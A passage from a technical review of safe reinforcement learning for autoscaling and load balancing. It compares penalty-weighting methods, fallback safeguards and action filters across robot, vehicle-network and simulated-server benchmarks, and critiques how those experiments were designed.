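CPO (2017) has no penalty weight to tune. Each update selects the policy change with the highest predicted reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one. If no change meets both conditions, the update aims only to reduce the cost. The predictions are local approximations, so the real cost can still exceed the limit. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 25, CPO ended with a cost of 19.6 on one task and 33.3 on another.

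*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) studies a penalty on uncertainty instead of on violations. The learner builds a model of its environment to predict the cost of each plan. These predictions are unreliable for actions it has rarely tried, so the simplest version adds κ/√n to the predicted cost, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. With κ = 2, this adds 1 point for an action tried four times and 0.2 points for one tried 100 times. The learner can therefore avoid an unfamiliar action before that action has caused any violation.

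Ma and colleagues argue against fixing κ in advance. The learner may still break the limit if κ is too low, while a value that is too high restricts exploration too much and can make training unstable. They therefore adjust κ during training, like a Lagrange multiplier. In small grid worlds, this method found nearly optimal policies without violations during training.

### Faster recovery from violations

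CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, uses a quadratic penalty to bring a policy back within the limit before the multiplier grows. The penalty's strength depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy.

Suppose the cost is 5 over the limit and the operator wants each update to remove about 30% of the excess, or 1.5. If changing the policy's parameters by one unit changes the cost by 10, the step should be 0.15 units. If it changes the cost by only 1, the step should be 1.5 units. An ordinary quadratic penalty instead produces a step ten times larger in the first case than in the second, which can overshoot the limit and start an oscillation. CSPO divides the penalty by the square of the cost's sensitivity to the parameters, which gives the right step in both cases, before the effects of the reward and the multiplier are added.

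The experiments cover nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In five of them, a simulated robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. In the other four, it has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Every algorithm trained for ten million steps in each of five runs with different random seeds. The cost limit was 25 per episode.

The table shows five of the tasks. PPO-Lag is PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a Lagrange multiplier added. IPO uses a penalty whose weight is fixed but whose value rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit. Each cell gives the final reward, then the final cost.

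| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,124 / 26.6 |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 1,826 / 23.8 |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 186 / 27.1 |
| PointGoal (hazards) | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.4 / 27.5 |
| CarButton (hazards) | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 1.13 / 34.7 |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while IPO exceeded it on eight. P3O, which uses the hinge penalty with a fixed weight of 20, did better than IPO on Hopper, with a reward of 1,255 and a cost of 24.4.

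CSPO's lead over the ordinary multiplier is less clear. On Ant, the confidence intervals of the two rewards overlap. On HalfCheetah, three other algorithms stayed within the limit and achieved rewards above 2,700, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured violations during training, but left out the first 30%, when a new learner is likely to do the most harm. After exceeding the limit, CSPO got back within it faster than PPO-Lag on every task. On Ant, it took an average of 5 epochs of 20,000 steps each, compared with 14 for PPO-Lag. But both methods were over the limit on Ant for about 122 of the 350 epochs counted. CSPO's violations there were shorter and more frequent, which might suit a service whose queues take time to build up, but would not use up any less of an error budget measured in minutes. On Hopper, by contrast, CSPO was over the limit in 13 epochs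 and PPO-Lag in 83.

This part of the comparison does not include IPO or P3O, so it shows how two ways of adjusting a penalty differ in training, but not how a fixed penalty would have performed.

### Calculating the multiplier afresh

An algorithm could calculate the best multiplier λ for the current policy each time instead of moving it in small steps. For a policy with average cost c and a limit d, the obvious calculation is to solve the dual problem, which minimises λ(d − c). The best λ is then zero when c is below d and the largest allowed value when c is above it. This result is useless because the penalty would switch between nothing and the maximum.

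Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective so that the answer varies smoothly. Between a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10, their multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,(c + m - d)$$

m is a second average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes that score well once the penalty is applied, and β is 0.1. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c. With a limit of 25 (and ignoring discounting), the penalty then begins at a cost of 12.5. The penalty weight is 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 3.5 at a cost of 30. The penalty therefore starts well before the learner breaks the limit, which leaves a safety margin.

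The method, SDLA, ended up with almost the same policy as an ordinary multiplier on Ant, but reached it with far fewer violations. These results are averages over five seeds with a limit of 25:

| Ant | Final reward | Final cost | Training updates over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 5,978 | 958 | not reported |
| PPO with a multiplier | 3,206 | 22.5 | 38.7% |
| PPO with SDLA | 3,200 | 19.7 | 6.7% |

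The final policies alone gave little reason to prefer SDLA. During training on Walker2d, however, another robot with a speed limit, SDLA reduced the share of updates over the limit from 41.7% to 13.0%.

The safety margin explains only part of this. Yu and colleagues tested a variant without the plain average c, whose penalty starts at the same cost and, when all episodes have equal costs, rises at the same rate. On Ant, this variant exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates. SDLA's multiplier also changed about 11 times as much per update as the ordinary one. A multiplier that hardly moves may be reacting too late, so a steady multiplier does not necessarily mean the learner is safe.

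A second set of experiments used HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks in which the learner sees a three-dimensional world through first-person images. Each task has three difficulty levels. One of the baselines, PPOCost, subtracts a penalty for costs from the reward, as most of the published server controllers do. Its results range from excellent to useless. Each cell again gives reward and then cost:

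| Task and level | Limit | No penalty | PPOCost | SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precipice Plunge, level 1 | 50 | 243.4 / 475.6 | 237.7 / 0.7 | 243.3 / 43.1 |
| Remedy Rush, level 2 | 5 | 61.9 / 62.2 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 44.0 / 4.7 |
| Detonator's Dilemma, level 3 | 5 | 49.4 / 23.7 | 50.0 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 3.9 |

In Precipice Plunge, the penalty eliminated nearly all of the cost and reduced the reward by about 2%. An operator would probably prefer that policy to SDLA's, which used most of the allowed cost for very little extra reward. In Remedy Rush, the learner avoided the penalty by doing almost nothing. In Detonator's Dilemma, the penalty barely changed the outcome, and the cost stayed at four times the limit. PPOCost met the limit in 11 of the 18 settings, sometimes only because it had stopped attempting the task.

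SDLA was the only method to meet the limit in all 18 settings, and in each setting it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. But this ranking depends heavily on treating the limit as an exact cut-off. PPOPID, which adjusts a multiplier with a feedback controller, exceeded the limit in nine settings, but never by more than 5%. In one of them it had a slightly higher reward than SDLA but was disqualified because its cost was 50.5 and the limit was 50. A method that aims exactly at the limit will exceed it about half the time, which a safety margin usually prevents. An operator could give PPOPID a similar margin by setting its limit to 45.

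### Fixed and adaptive prices in a vehicle network

The comparison closest to bandwidth sharing is in *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which simulates eight vehicles near a crossroads. Every 10 milliseconds, each vehicle chooses one of 14 radio channels and one of three power levels, and broadcasts a packet to those nearby. Two vehicles on the same channel cannot hear each other, and they interfere with others. The vehicles also transmit separately to a roadside station. The broadcasts can disturb these transmissions, whose data rate is the reward.

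On average, at most 10% of all broadcasts may fail, and in any time step, at most 3% of those between vehicles that could collide within 1.5 seconds. The vehicles may occupy no more than 65% of the channels on average, and the data rate to the station must meet a minimum.

The adaptive method gives each limit its own multiplier, which changes after every episode. It also adds a conflict term, which penalizes nearby vehicles when they are likely to pick the same channel. The multiplier for failed broadcasts sets most of that term's weight. The fixed version uses the same neural networks and costs, but subtracts the penalties from the reward with constant weights of 5, 2, 1 and 1 for the four limits and 5 for conflicts.

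Peng and colleagues trained both versions for 500 episodes with five seeds, then tested each policy alone and with a filter that lets neighbouring vehicles compare their choices and change conflicting ones before transmitting.

| Policy | Broadcasts delivered | Choices of channel the filter changed | Seeds meeting all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, alone | 66.2% | none | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed, alone | 0% | none | 0 of 5 |
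| Adaptive, with filter | 92.2% | 45.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Fixed, with filter | 91.7% | 68.2% | 4 of 5 |

The study does not give the rewards for this comparison. Without the filter, the adaptive policy was clearly better, though still far from the required 90%. With the filter, almost all of the difference disappeared. An operator who looked only at the filtered results could easily miss that one policy had learned nothing useful about sharing channels.

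The fixed penalty appears to have been large enough to matter, even though the delivery rate was zero. If every broadcast fails, the failure rate is 90 percentage points over its limit, and at a weight of 5 the penalty is 4.5 points per step. The study's upper bound on the data-rate reward is about 1.8 points per step. The policy therefore scored very badly on the reward it was trained on, and the learner failed to find a better policy. The adaptive weight would have taken at least 111 episodes to reach 5, even with every broadcast failing, so the adaptive learner faced much smaller penalties early in training.

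The two versions seem to differ in how they learn in two ways, although Peng and colleagues describe adaptive pricing as the only difference. In the adaptive version, the conflict term also acts directly on each vehicle's probabilities of choosing each channel. In the fixed version, it is part of the reward, so it affects the policy only through a second network's estimate of future rewards. When Peng and colleagues removed the conflict term from the adaptive version, all five trained policies put every vehicle on the same channel and delivered nothing. To isolate the effect of adaptive prices, an experiment would have to keep the direct conflict term and hold its weight constant.

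Fixed penalties can also work on this task. The study includes three other learning methods with fixed weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, all trained for 2,000 episodes. Without the filter, they delivered 56%, 62% and 81% of broadcasts, compared with 75% for the adaptive method after the same amount of training. With the filter, all three delivered slightly more than the adaptive method and met the limits with every seed. These results show that fixed penalties do not always collapse, but not that they are better than adaptive ones, because the methods use different networks and algorithms.

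The counts of successful seeds are too imprecise to distinguish five out of five from four out of five. When Peng and colleagues tested the adaptive policies from the 2,000-episode runs on a new set of episodes, the number that met the limits fell from five to three.

### How carefully researchers tuned the fixed penalties

A new method can look better because its designers spent more effort tuning it. Belouadah and colleagues used two values for the fraction of the excess that CSPO is set to remove, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks, while IPO and P3O each had a single penalty factor for all nine tasks. A penalty factor that suits a robot earning 3,000 points per episode may be a poor fit for one earning 1 point. A version of CSPO that sets the fraction automatically kept to the limit about as well as the tuned version, which makes it less likely that tuning explains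 CSPO's success. That result does not show how well IPO or P3O would have done with a separate factor for each type of task.

SDLA needed less tuning, since Yu and colleagues used the same settings for the robots and the image-based tasks. When they varied β from 0.1 to infinity, the final cost stayed below 25 and the reward ranged only from 3,086 to 3,200. But their HASARD baselines came from an archive, with three runs each instead of five. The PPOCost results show that a penalty can be far too strong for one task and far too weak for another, but not what the best weight for each task could have achieved.

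In the vehicle study, Peng and colleagues chose the fixed weights from four candidates, using one seed and half the training time of the final runs. With the chosen weights, no broadcasts were delivered in the final runs with any of the five seeds. Either the search was too small or no weights would have worked in that design, and the experiment cannot show which.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, varied a weight much more widely. Their learner is a simulated tutor that chooses what a student should work on next. It earns reward for keeping the student engaged, and the harm to avoid is engagement without learning. They added a term to the reward and trained the tutor at five weights for it, from 0.05 to 5, with ten seeds and a course of 25 concepts. Every weight gave a reward of 34.79 and a score of 70.52 on their index of harmful engagement, the same as without the added term.

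Their explanation is that the weight multiplied the student's progress in a single step, which was close to zero in such a long course. If progress is 0.0001 per step, raising the weight from 0.05 to 5 raises the term from 0.000005 to 0.0005, still negligible next to the reward for engagement. Tuning the weight does little when the term carries almost no signal. An autoscaler would have the same problem if its penalty used the average latency over a day, because one decision would hardly change that average.

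That explanation may be wrong, though. The paper first defines the penalty as applying to the costs themselves, and those costs are large. In a smaller course of 15 concepts, the cost of engagement without learning totals 27 per episode, against a reward of 35. A penalty with a weight of 1 should have changed the policy, yet the penalized learner matched the unpenalized one in every reported digit, including the spread between seeds. Even a small change in the reward would normally alter a neural network's training slightly, so the penalty may never have reached the learner. The baseline results for one real dataset of student records also match those of the 15-concept simulation digit for digit.

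The proposed method, which uses multipliers and also blocks topics whose prerequisites the student has not mastered, lowered the index to 39.16 and met all its limits with eight of the ten seeds. Because the method combines two changes, the experiment does not isolate how much the multipliers contributed. A fixed penalty would have been enough in the paper's simplest example, where the harmful action earns 1 point and the useful one 0.6, so any penalty weight above 0.4 makes the useful action the better choice.

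A more convincing test would train the fixed-penalty version at many weights on every task, with several seeds each, and plot reward against cost. If the adjusted method did better than every point on that curve, its advantage could not be due to a poorly tuned fixed weight. If it only matched the best point, it might still be worth using because it would need fewer training runs.

### What robot tasks leave out

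In the speed-limit tasks, a robot incurs a cost in the same step that it moves too fast, and the cost stops as soon as it slows down. The vehicle network is similar because the simulation treats each broadcast separately, so a failed one does not delay the next. In a web service, by contrast, violations can start minutes after the action that caused them and continue after the controller has corrected it.

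Most benchmark tasks also reset after each episode, so one policy's mistakes do not add to the next policy's violations. Suppose a reckless autoscaling policy leaves a backlog that takes five minutes to clear, and the training algorithm then switches to a cautious one. The cautious policy starts with five minutes of violations that it did not cause. Any rule that adjusts the penalty weight using the latest measured violations will raise it, even though the policy has already improved. The published tests of CSPO and SDLA do not cover this situation.

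Another weakness of CSPO, which Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs accurate estimates of how the policy affects the cost, and these estimates become noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. This matters for services because SLO violations are usually both rare and abrupt.

These methods would also need an impractical amount of data to train on a single live service. At one decision every 15 seconds, the ten million training steps of the CSPO experiments would take almost five years. The algorithm updates its multiplier once every 20,000 steps, or every three and a half days, which is too slow to follow a daily traffic cycle. These methods would therefore have to train in a simulator or on many services at once.

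A policy trained in a simulator may meet traffic conditions it wasn't trained on. Peng and colleagues tested this by raising the vehicles' speed from 8–16 to 20–33 metres per second without retraining. Even with the filter, the highest failure rate between vehicles on a collision course rose from 2.1% to 5.9%, almost twice the limit, and none of the five policies met all the requirements. With 12 vehicles instead of eight, only one policy met them all. Their multipliers adapt only during training, so the deployed policy, like one trained with fixed weights, can't respond to new violations.

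## Simulated servers: autoscaling and load balancing

Simulated services come closer to an operator's problem than robots or vehicles do. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published RLScale-Bench, which compares six learning algorithms with the standard Kubernetes rule on their simulated autoscaler. If v is 1 in a step with a violation and 0 otherwise, the reward for each step is

$$r = -(0.01 \times \text{replicas} + \lambda v), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

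One violation carries the same penalty as running 100 replicas for one step, although the autoscaler can run at most ten. An extra replica is therefore worth running whenever it lowers the chance of a violation by more than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds on one traffic pattern, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then tested the trained policies on that pattern and five others: constant traffic, a regular wave, a steady ramp, random bursts and a sudden tripling. The rule targets 70% processor load and needs no training. Each table cell gives the cost as a multiple of the rule's cost, followed by the number of violations.

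| Controller | Random walk | Random bursts | Sudden tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes rule | 1.00 / 10.8 | 1.00 / 30.0 | 1.00 / 15.0 |
| PPO | 1.13 / 12.6 | 1.24 / 13.7 | 1.43 / 19.1 |
| SAC | 1.28 / 1.9 | 1.48 / 8.1 | 1.86 / 18.9 |
| DDPG | 0.34 / 791.9 | 0.44 / 125.0 | 0.52 / 300.0 |

On all six patterns, the rule was the cheapest of the controllers that kept violations low. The rule, PPO and SAC all had no violations on the constant, wave and ramp patterns. Learning helped most with random bursts, where PPO had less than half as many violations as the rule at 24% higher cost. On the sudden tripling, every learner had more violations than the rule, although the paper's abstract also lists this as a pattern where the best learners beat the rule.

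An operator could probably also reduce the rule's violations by lowering its target. A target of 56% instead of 70% would keep roughly a quarter more replicas running for the same traffic, which is about as many extra replicas as PPO's policy used. Zhang and colleagues tested only the 70% target, so their results don't show whether PPO used its extra replicas any better than a rule with a lower target would have.

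### More violations than steps

The paper describes the violation figures as counts of steps. Each test run has 240 steps, but DDPG has 988.6 violations on the ramp. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

The figures are most likely in seconds. The rule's 15.0 and 30.0 are exactly one and two decision intervals of 15 seconds. DDPG's results also fit, because it always ran one replica, which should fail at about the same traffic level on both the ramp and the wave pattern. On the ramp, traffic rises from 50 to 250 requests a minute over an hour, so if the replica failed for the last 988.6 seconds, it failed once traffic passed about 195 requests a minute. On the wave pattern, the 753.5 seconds of violations match the time traffic spends above about 184 requests a minute.

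This doesn't explain the rule's 10.8 violations on the random walk, a figure that doesn't vary between seeds. It would make sense only as an average over several runs, because 10.8 seconds is less than one step.

Which controller did better on the reward depends on whether violations are counted in seconds or steps. DDPG's cost gives the price of one replica, so during random bursts the rule must have run about 2.3 replicas on average and PPO about 2.8. Over an hour, replicas add about 5.5 points to the rule's penalty and 6.8 to PPO's. If violations are in seconds, the rule broke the limit in two steps and PPO in about one, so the total penalties are almost tied at 7.5 and 7.7 points. If they are in steps, the totals are about 35 and 20, and PPO is clearly better.

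### The controller that settled on one replica

DDPG ended up running a single replica in all five seeds, although the numbers indicate that running more would have reduced its total penalty. If the violations are in seconds, a single replica broke the limit in 22% of steps on the training pattern, so it lost 0.01 points per step for the server and 0.22 for violations, or 0.23 in total. PPO ran about three replicas with few violations and lost about 0.035 per step. One replica would have been the better choice only if λ had been below about 0.1 instead of 1.

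DDPG therefore failed to find a policy that would have earned a much higher reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the conversion of its continuous output into a whole number of replicas. DDPG learns by following the slope of its estimated reward. Small changes in the output usually leave the number of replicas unchanged and occasionally make it jump, so most of the time there is no slope to follow. They add that 50,000 training steps may have been too few, but they didn't try longer runs.

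The conversion can't be the whole explanation, because SAC used the same one and had the fewest violations of any controller during random bursts. Exploration may account for the difference. SAC draws its outputs at random, while DDPG and its close relative TD3 compute a single number and explore only if someone adds noise to it. The published settings list no exploration noise for either algorithm, and the software library Zhang and colleagues used adds none by default.

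The TD3 results support the idea that the output got stuck. TD3's violation figures are 60% of DDPG's on every pattern (for example, 452.1 against 753.5 on the wave), and the spread between seeds matches what would happen if three seeds behaved exactly like DDPG and two had no violations. The average cost implies that those two ran about ten replicas, the maximum. All ten runs of DDPG and TD3 therefore seem to have ended at either the minimum or the maximum number of replicas, as they would if the controller always removed two replicas per step or always added two.

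Zhang and colleagues used only one penalty weight, so the benchmark can't show how the other algorithms would respond to a different one. A larger penalty probably would not have helped DDPG, since the existing penalty already made one replica a terrible choice.

### Comparison with a weak rule

The choice of scaling rule can matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. Khilji and colleagues re-tested an autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019. The autoscaler learns while it runs, and its cost function weights SLO violations at 0.90, resources at 0.09 and configuration changes at 0.01. Its simulator comes with a simple threshold rule, and Khilji and colleagues added a more realistic version of the Kubernetes rule, which ignores deviations of less than 10% and waits 300 seconds before removing replicas.

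The table shows how much lower the learner's cost was than each rule's, in the paper's cost units. A negative number means the rule had the lower cost.

| Condition | Against the threshold rule | Against the Kubernetes rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements ten seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| More very long requests | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Deliberately corrupted measurements | −91.0 | −36.8 |

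With old measurements, the threshold rule kept switching between the minimum and maximum number of replicas, and the service was repeatedly overloaded about threefold. This failure caused the learner's large lead. Khilji and colleagues also tried eight settings of the Kubernetes rule, and the learner's lead with old measurements never exceeded 62.

The weighted cost also hid a large difference in behaviour. Under normal conditions, the learner changed the configuration about 1,500 times per test window, and the threshold rule changed it 56 times. If each change counts as 1, a weight of 0.01 means that 1,500 changes add only 15 points to the weighted cost. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead grew about fivefold. However, like Shaikh and colleagues, they rescored finished runs without retraining the learner. They recommend reporting violations, configuration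 changes, overload peaks and the slowest response times separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

In another check, turning off the autoscaler's learning during the test tripled its cost, from 204 to 609. This matters for exploration because, at least for this design, training once and then freezing the policy was not a substitute for learning in operation.

### Training wheels for a load balancer

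A controller makes mistakes on a live service for as long as it keeps learning there. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) propose a safeguard that they compare to training wheels on a bicycle.

The simulated load balancer sends each request to one of ten servers of different speeds. It also decides how long to wait for an answer before sending a duplicate to another server, a practice called *hedging*. A duplicate helps if the original request is stuck behind a slow one, but it adds load. The learner is penalized for the number of unfinished requests, added up over time. Without protection, it sent too many duplicates and chose servers badly, and queues grew out of control within the first 1% of the experiment.

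The safety test requires every server's queue to be shorter than 100 requests. It uses queue length because the controller can't measure overload directly, and a long queue is a reasonable warning sign. If any queue reaches 100, a fallback policy takes over, sending each request to the server with the shortest queue and never sending duplicates. This policy isn't especially fast, but it eventually empties the queues as long as the total load is below the servers' total capacity. The learner resumes control once the queues are empty.

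Mao and colleagues also penalize the learner for every moment the fallback policy is in control. The learner minimises

$$\sum_i \Delta t_i\,(M_i + \beta f_i)$$

where Δtᵢ is the length of step i, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and fᵢ is 1 if the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. They set β to 500, so a second under the fallback costs as much as 500 extra unfinished requests for a second.

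The learner is penalized for time under the fallback because the fallback performs better than an untrained learner. Suppose the learner's early policy averages 300 unfinished requests and the fallback averages 100. With β = 0, the learner can improve its score most easily by overloading one server so that the fallback takes over. With β = 500, the total penalty under the fallback is 600 per second (100 for unfinished requests plus β), so the learner scores better by staying in control and improving its own policy.

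The penalty β deters the learner from provoking the fallback only if it is larger than the performance gap between the two policies. If the early policy averaged 700 unfinished requests, the learner would still gain by provoking the fallback. An operator choosing β therefore needs a rough idea of how badly an untrained learner performs.

Mao and colleagues argue for the penalty but don't test it separately. They compare a learner with full protection to one with none, so their experiments don't show how a learner performs with the fallback but no penalty (β = 0).

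In the main experiment, the workload changed three times: large requests became rarer, then the arrival rate doubled, and then the servers' speeds were shuffled. Each time, a queue soon grew past 100 requests under the old policy, and the fallback took over. No queue reached 300 requests, and response times stayed below the 100-millisecond target. The learner then adapted, and on two of the workloads its response times were 9.8% and 11.5% lower than those of the best fixed rule.

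The controller explores most when unsafe states have just returned. If the fallback has been idle for 500,000 decisions and then starts to intervene again, each intervention raises the weight of the entropy bonus by 1, up to a limit of 10. The weight then falls by 0.0001 per decision, so it takes 100,000 decisions to fall from 10 to zero. The controller explores more at this point because a sudden return of unsafe states suggests that the workload has changed, in which case the old policy is no longer much use. Exploring more during an overload would be too risky without the fallback.

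### When the protection preserves the best policy

Mao and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of this method. They modify a decision problem so that entering any of a set of unsafe states brings an infinite penalty and can't be undone. If the best policy for the original problem never enters an unsafe state, it is also the best policy for the modified problem, because the change lowers only the scores of policies that enter unsafe states.

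The load balancer differs from this idealised version because β is 500 and the fallback leads back to safety. Strictly speaking, it also fails the theorem's condition. Requests arrive at random and some take a very long time, so there is always a tiny chance that 1,000 are waiting at once. With ten servers, at least one queue must then have reached 100, whatever the policy does. An infinite penalty would therefore give every policy a score of minus infinity, so good and bad policies would score the same in the changed problem.

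With a finite β, the penalty is nearly harmless if a good policy rarely trips the safety test and needs the fallback. Suppose the best policy averages 50 unfinished requests and needs the fallback 0.2% of the time. The penalty adds 500 × 0.002 = 1, so the learner would prefer a more cautious policy that never needs the fallback only if that policy averages fewer than 51 unfinished requests, which is at most 2% worse. If the best policy needed the fallback 5% of the time, the penalty would add 25, and the learner might choose a policy that is up to 50% worse. An operator who sets the safety test too strictly could therefore make the learner avoid queues that are a normal part of efficient operation.

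### Safeguards under changing workloads

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) uses similar protection in simulations based on recorded traffic from a large web provider. One job in ten takes ten times longer than normal. A fixed rule chooses the server for each job, and the learner decides only when to send a duplicate. Every half-second, it picks one of six waiting times from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns duplicates off. The reward is the negative of the 95th percentile latency.

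If any queue exceeds 50 jobs, a safeguard turns duplicates off until every queue has fewer than three. This condition is easier to meet than one requiring every queue to be empty. If ten servers were each busy 70% of the time, independently, all ten would be idle at once only 0.0006% of the time.

Without the safeguard, latency during exploration could be ten times higher than the worst latency with it. Some unprotected runs never learned, and their queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs. Once queues are long enough, every job takes more than 300 milliseconds, so the proxy duplicates every job whichever waiting time the learner picks. If duplicates take as much work as originals, this raises a service's load from 60% of its capacity to 120%. The queues can then drain only if the learner turns duplication off, which it needs time to discover. Meanwhile the queues keep growing, so the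 learner keeps facing situations it has never seen.

In such a run, the learner can't learn from a penalty for long queues. The reward already reflects the very high latency, but the learner never stays in one situation long enough to find out which action reduces it. The safeguard limits the harm to users and returns the service to conditions where the learner can learn.

Hamadanian and colleagues don't mention a penalty for using the safeguard, yet their learner found good policies. This may be because turning duplicates off, as the safeguard does, is also one of the learner's seven actions, so it has no reason to provoke an emergency to get the same effect. In the load balancer of Mao and colleagues, however, the learner could imitate the fallback only after learning to compare ten queue lengths. Therefore, β may matter more when the fallback is hard to learn.

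Exploration takes a long time even with a safeguard. The learner needs about 728,000 decisions to converge on one workload, which takes more than four days at two decisions a second. A single learner also forgets earlier workloads, so it may have to relearn them when they return. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore train a separate policy for each type of workload, explore once for each, and use arrival rates and job sizes to detect which type is active. On a trace that changed slowly over a day, this improved the slowest response times by 22% on average compared with a single learner. The single learner does worse partly because busy periods produce much larger penalties than quiet ones and dominate its training.

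The autoscaler AWARE starts from a policy trained offline, which avoids much of the early exploration. However, Hamadanian and colleagues found that latency was worse when policies trained on one workload were tested on another, even a fairly similar one.

Protection can also leave a gap in what the controller learns. In a second case study, on video streaming, the learner controls picture quality only while the viewer's device has plenty of video in reserve, and a simple rule takes over when the reserve runs low. The learner therefore gets no training with a low reserve, and would be unprepared if the operator later removed the rule. Hamadanian and colleagues avoid this by giving the learner a reserve figure lower than the real one, so that it trains on difficult decisions without interrupting anyone's video. This works because it is easy to calculate how the reserve changes after each decision.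 The method would be much harder to use for a web service, because the effect of an imaginary backlog on response times is not easy to calculate.

### Correcting unsafe actions

A fallback policy takes over only after a warning sign. A controller that can predict an action's effect can replace an unsafe action before it does any harm. *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dinh, Pham and Leguay, 2024) compares this approach with a penalty in the reward.

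Their simulated company network connects a headquarters and three branches, each with a private line and an internet connection. The learner decides how to split traffic between them. Its reward falls with the average delay and with the load on the busiest link. The load term is necessary because a learner penalized only for average delay can lower it by congesting a link so that the network rejects some of the traffic.

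With only this reward, two learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG, overloaded links early in training, and the network had to reject traffic. DDPG did it again around episode 6,000. After training, neither algorithm overloaded a link in the tests. The penalty was therefore enough to produce a good final policy but not to protect the network during exploration.

Dinh and colleagues then added a correction step. Whenever the learner proposes a traffic split that would overload a link, the controller tries up to 20,000 similar splits and uses the closest one that overloads nothing. The learner trains on the corrected action and receives no penalty for the correction. With PPO and the best of three search methods, the network rejected no traffic during training, and delays in the tests were close to the best possible.

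The search is a heuristic and may miss a safe split, in which case the controller uses the least overloaded one it found. The method also depends on knowing the traffic and the capacity of each link, which makes it easy to predict whether a split is safe. An untrained autoscaler doesn't have this information. A link can also be slow without being overloaded. In the simulation, the queueing delay on a link is 1/(capacity − load). The safety condition allows loads of both 7.5 and 14.9 on an internet link with a capacity of 15 megabits a second, but the delay at 14.9 is 75 times the delay at 7.5.

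*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for leaving out the penalty. If a filter replaces unsafe actions and is permissive enough, the best policy under the filter earns the same long-run reward as the best safe policy without one. The filter must stay in place after training. Mao and colleagues also keep their fallback in deployment, but they want the learner to stop relying on it. The theorem concerns long-run reward, so it doesn't rule out a learner getting stuck relying on the fallback during training, which is the problem β is meant to solve.

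*AutoSafe*, the method in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), also leaves the reward and the learning objective unchanged. It blends the learner's action with a safe fallback action instead of switching abruptly between them at a threshold. This could suit a load balancer that splits traffic by percentages, but it suits an autoscaler less well because blending "add two replicas" with "remove one" usually gives a fractional number of replicas.

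A controller without a penalty may keep relying on the fallback, and you can't tell from performance figures alone. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) also reports the share of actions that come from the fallback. In one test, swinging up a simulated pendulum, a partly trained learner reached the goal in 77% of runs, with an average score of −341. The fallback always reached it but scored −373. Together they always reached it and scored −215, better than either alone, but the fallback chose 88% of the actions. An operator who saw only the combined score might conclude that the learner was ready to work alone. For a web service, the equivalent figure is the share of time under the fallback, which should be easy to log.

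In *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024) control networks of queues by combining a neural network with a classical policy known to keep queues stable. The classical policy intervenes to stop the queues from growing out of control. This breaks what they call the *extrapolation loop*, in which long queues and bad choices reinforce each other, as happened in the failed runs of Hamadanian and colleagues.

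Wigmore and colleagues prove that the combined controller keeps the average backlog finite throughout learning, without resetting the network. In their experiments, it outperformed classical policies and earlier learning methods. The guarantee rules out a queue that grows without limit, but the average backlog could still be far too large to meet an SLO, and responses could stay slow for a week.

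### Backlogs and crashes in the simulators

The formulas that Zhang and colleagues publish for RLScale-Bench don't include a queue. Latency depends only on current traffic per replica and rises steeply under overload. If traffic exceeds capacity for five minutes and the controller then adds enough replicas, latency returns to normal immediately because there is no backlog to clear. The benchmark therefore leaves out much of the harm caused by reacting late, and it probably understates the value of acting before traffic arrives. It also can't be used to test whether a learner neglects a service with a large backlog. Zhang and colleagues say their simulator may miss effects such as node failures, network delays under load and competition between customers.

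Dinh and colleagues also calculate delay from the current load alone, so congestion in one step doesn't carry over to the next. They name a more realistic network simulator and a physical testbed as future work.

In the simulators of Mao and colleagues and of Hamadanian and colleagues, servers keep working however long their queues get. But in a cascading failure like the one Google describes, servers crash, which reduces total capacity just when the shortest-queue fallback needs it. An operator would also need a fallback that rejects requests.

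Old measurements could also undermine the fallback. Suppose several load balancers together handle 500 requests a second, and each sees queue lengths that are ten seconds old. For ten seconds, they all send their requests to the server that used to have the shortest queue, so it receives 5,000 requests. Mao and colleagues assume that the load balancer knows the current queue lengths, which is realistic for a single load balancer that keeps its own count but less so for a large service with many load balancers.

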